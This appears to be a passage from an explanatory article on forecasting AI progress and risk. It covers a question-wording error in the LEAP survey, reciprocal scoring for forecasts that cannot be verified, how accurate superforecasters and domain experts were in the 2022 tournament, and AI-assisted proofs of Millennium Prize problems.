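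A forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She also thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if rapid progress happens, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. By her estimates, the overall chance that "rapid" is the most common choice is (23% × 90%) + (77% × 20%), or about 36%.

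The percentage of panelists who choose "rapid" is a third quantity, and her best forecast of it can differ from her 23% probability of rapid progress. Suppose she expects 70% of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. If the institute penalizes the square of the error, as it did here, she should give the probability-weighted average, about 32%. If it penalizes the size of the error, she should give 20%, the more likely of the two results.

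Hardly anyone fills in a long survey this way. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the respondents were answering. The institute corrected its report and now describes the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

The institute defended the question itself. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but researchers can count the panel's votes and check who predicted them well. Ezra Karger, who works on the panel, added that the group's judgment is more useful than one person's. Even if a panelist would choose "rapid" whatever happened, researchers can still learn something from that panelist's prediction of how the others will vote. He also objected that several pieces of evidence supported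 each of the report's main findings, so the error had no large effect on its results.

That is fair to the rest of the report, but it doesn't make the 23% reliable. As titotal says, an expert who answers 50% might be unsure about AI or might think the panel will vote at random. Titotal would ask for the probability directly and add a second question that researchers can score.

The error also matters for risk forecasts. It doesn't affect the panel's later estimates of the risk with slow and rapid progress, because those questions weren't about votes. But combining those estimates into one overall risk requires the probability of each scenario, which the 23% does not provide.

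Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, and that respondents couldn't choose anything slower. This might have made them expect more progress than they otherwise would. A member of the institute's team replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that "best match" covers anything slower.

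### Can forecasters earn rewards when nobody can check the answer?

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for being close to what happened. That doesn't work for a forecast about 2100, and it works even less well for extinction, because no forecaster would be alive to receive the reward. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking employees whether their firm will go bankrupt and paying them for accuracy at the end of the quarter. They get paid only if the firm survives, so they always earn the most by reporting zero risk of bankruptcy.

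Reciprocal scoring is one way around this. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for accurately predicting the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly, her best prediction of their median is her own best estimate of the truth.

The method has a weakness, which is that people can agree on something false. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, but they could also skip the research and all answer zero. If each expects the others to answer zero, none of them gains by answering differently. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster known to work hard can prevent this, because the others then have to do the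 research to match that person's answer.

A forecaster who knows something that others don't loses points by using it. Large teams help if somebody in the other group is likely to find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But a forecaster would still lose points for using an insight that only a few specialists could have, and some of the important knowledge about AI safeguards may be like that.

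The main test of reciprocal scoring took place in June 2021. Karger and colleagues randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and asked them to forecast the weather, oil prices, Covid cases and similar quantities at the end of the month. In the first group, the people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes won money. In the second, the winners were those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the winners were drawn at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against real outcomes.

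Lehmann notes that these participants were predicting people they probably considered better forecasters than themselves. Tournament participants predict their peers, so they may have less reason to treat the other group's answer as a proxy for the truth. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding unverifiable answers and found the evidence for them too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. In an experiment on a related method, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and were less truthful than people paid a fixed fee.

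The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about dates after 2030. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates, as these medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100 show.

| | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If this skill is a sign of good judgment about the distant future, the low figures deserve more weight. But the best fifth of the experts is only five people. Also, superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other. They may have predicted each other well because they already knew each other's views.

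### How accurate have these forecasters been?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the outcomes that later occurred. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

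| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. Those figures judge both groups much too harshly, because language models improving faster than expected could explain all four results. The experts still did better than the superforecasters on each question.

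The superforecasters and the experts had nearly identical accuracy overall on questions in the experts' own fields, partly because both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The superforecasters tended to expect little change, which made them more accurate than the experts about hydrogen but less accurate about AI.

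Typical members of both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, and they would do equally well on questions about AI catastrophes until the first one occurred.

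LEAP's experts also expected progress to take longer than it did. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, by 2040. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Two months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI model, Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day.

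The early date is surprising under a 60% forecast, though the event happening doesn't make the forecast wrong. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would have meant less than 10% by the end of 2026. Other forecasters seem to have been just as slow to adjust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

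Even this result might not settle every forecast about it, because a forecast that AI will help solve a problem and a forecast that someone will win the prize for it can have different outcomes. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem, but it hasn't decided whether to pay Alpöge, because it wrote its rules before AI could do this kind of work, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

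### Do mistakes about capability make the risk forecasts wrong?

Underestimating AI's abilities affects a risk forecast mainly by making advanced AI seem further away. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. So even if the superforecasters' timelines are far too long, correcting them would close only part of the gap. The rest comes from what they expect AGI to do and how well they expect people to respond, and AI's results on mathematics tests can't show whether those expectations are right.

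The mistakes would matter more if they came from a general habit of expecting things to stay the same, because that habit could also explain the low forecasts of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no link between forecasters' accuracy so far on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, including extinction. This is weak evidence, though, because the questions cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so someone could understand AI very well and still score badly on the rest.

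Forecasters have underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, but they also overestimated how much it would help novices in the 2025 laboratory experiment. Forecasters who raised every estimate of harm in proportion to how far they had underestimated benchmark scores would have predicted that experiment's result poorly.

People draw opposite conclusions from the Riemann proof for a similar reason. Yudkowsky argues that its methods should make AI very good at anything people can reliably test, including building better AI. If so, forecasters should expect a faster takeoff, and most of them think that would be more dangerous. *Understanding AI* also considers the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case the proof is much weaker evidence about the risk.

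The tournament's next large set of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters considered 1% likely and experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters' timelines will look much worse than they do now, but their forecast of what happens after AGI arrives will still be untested.
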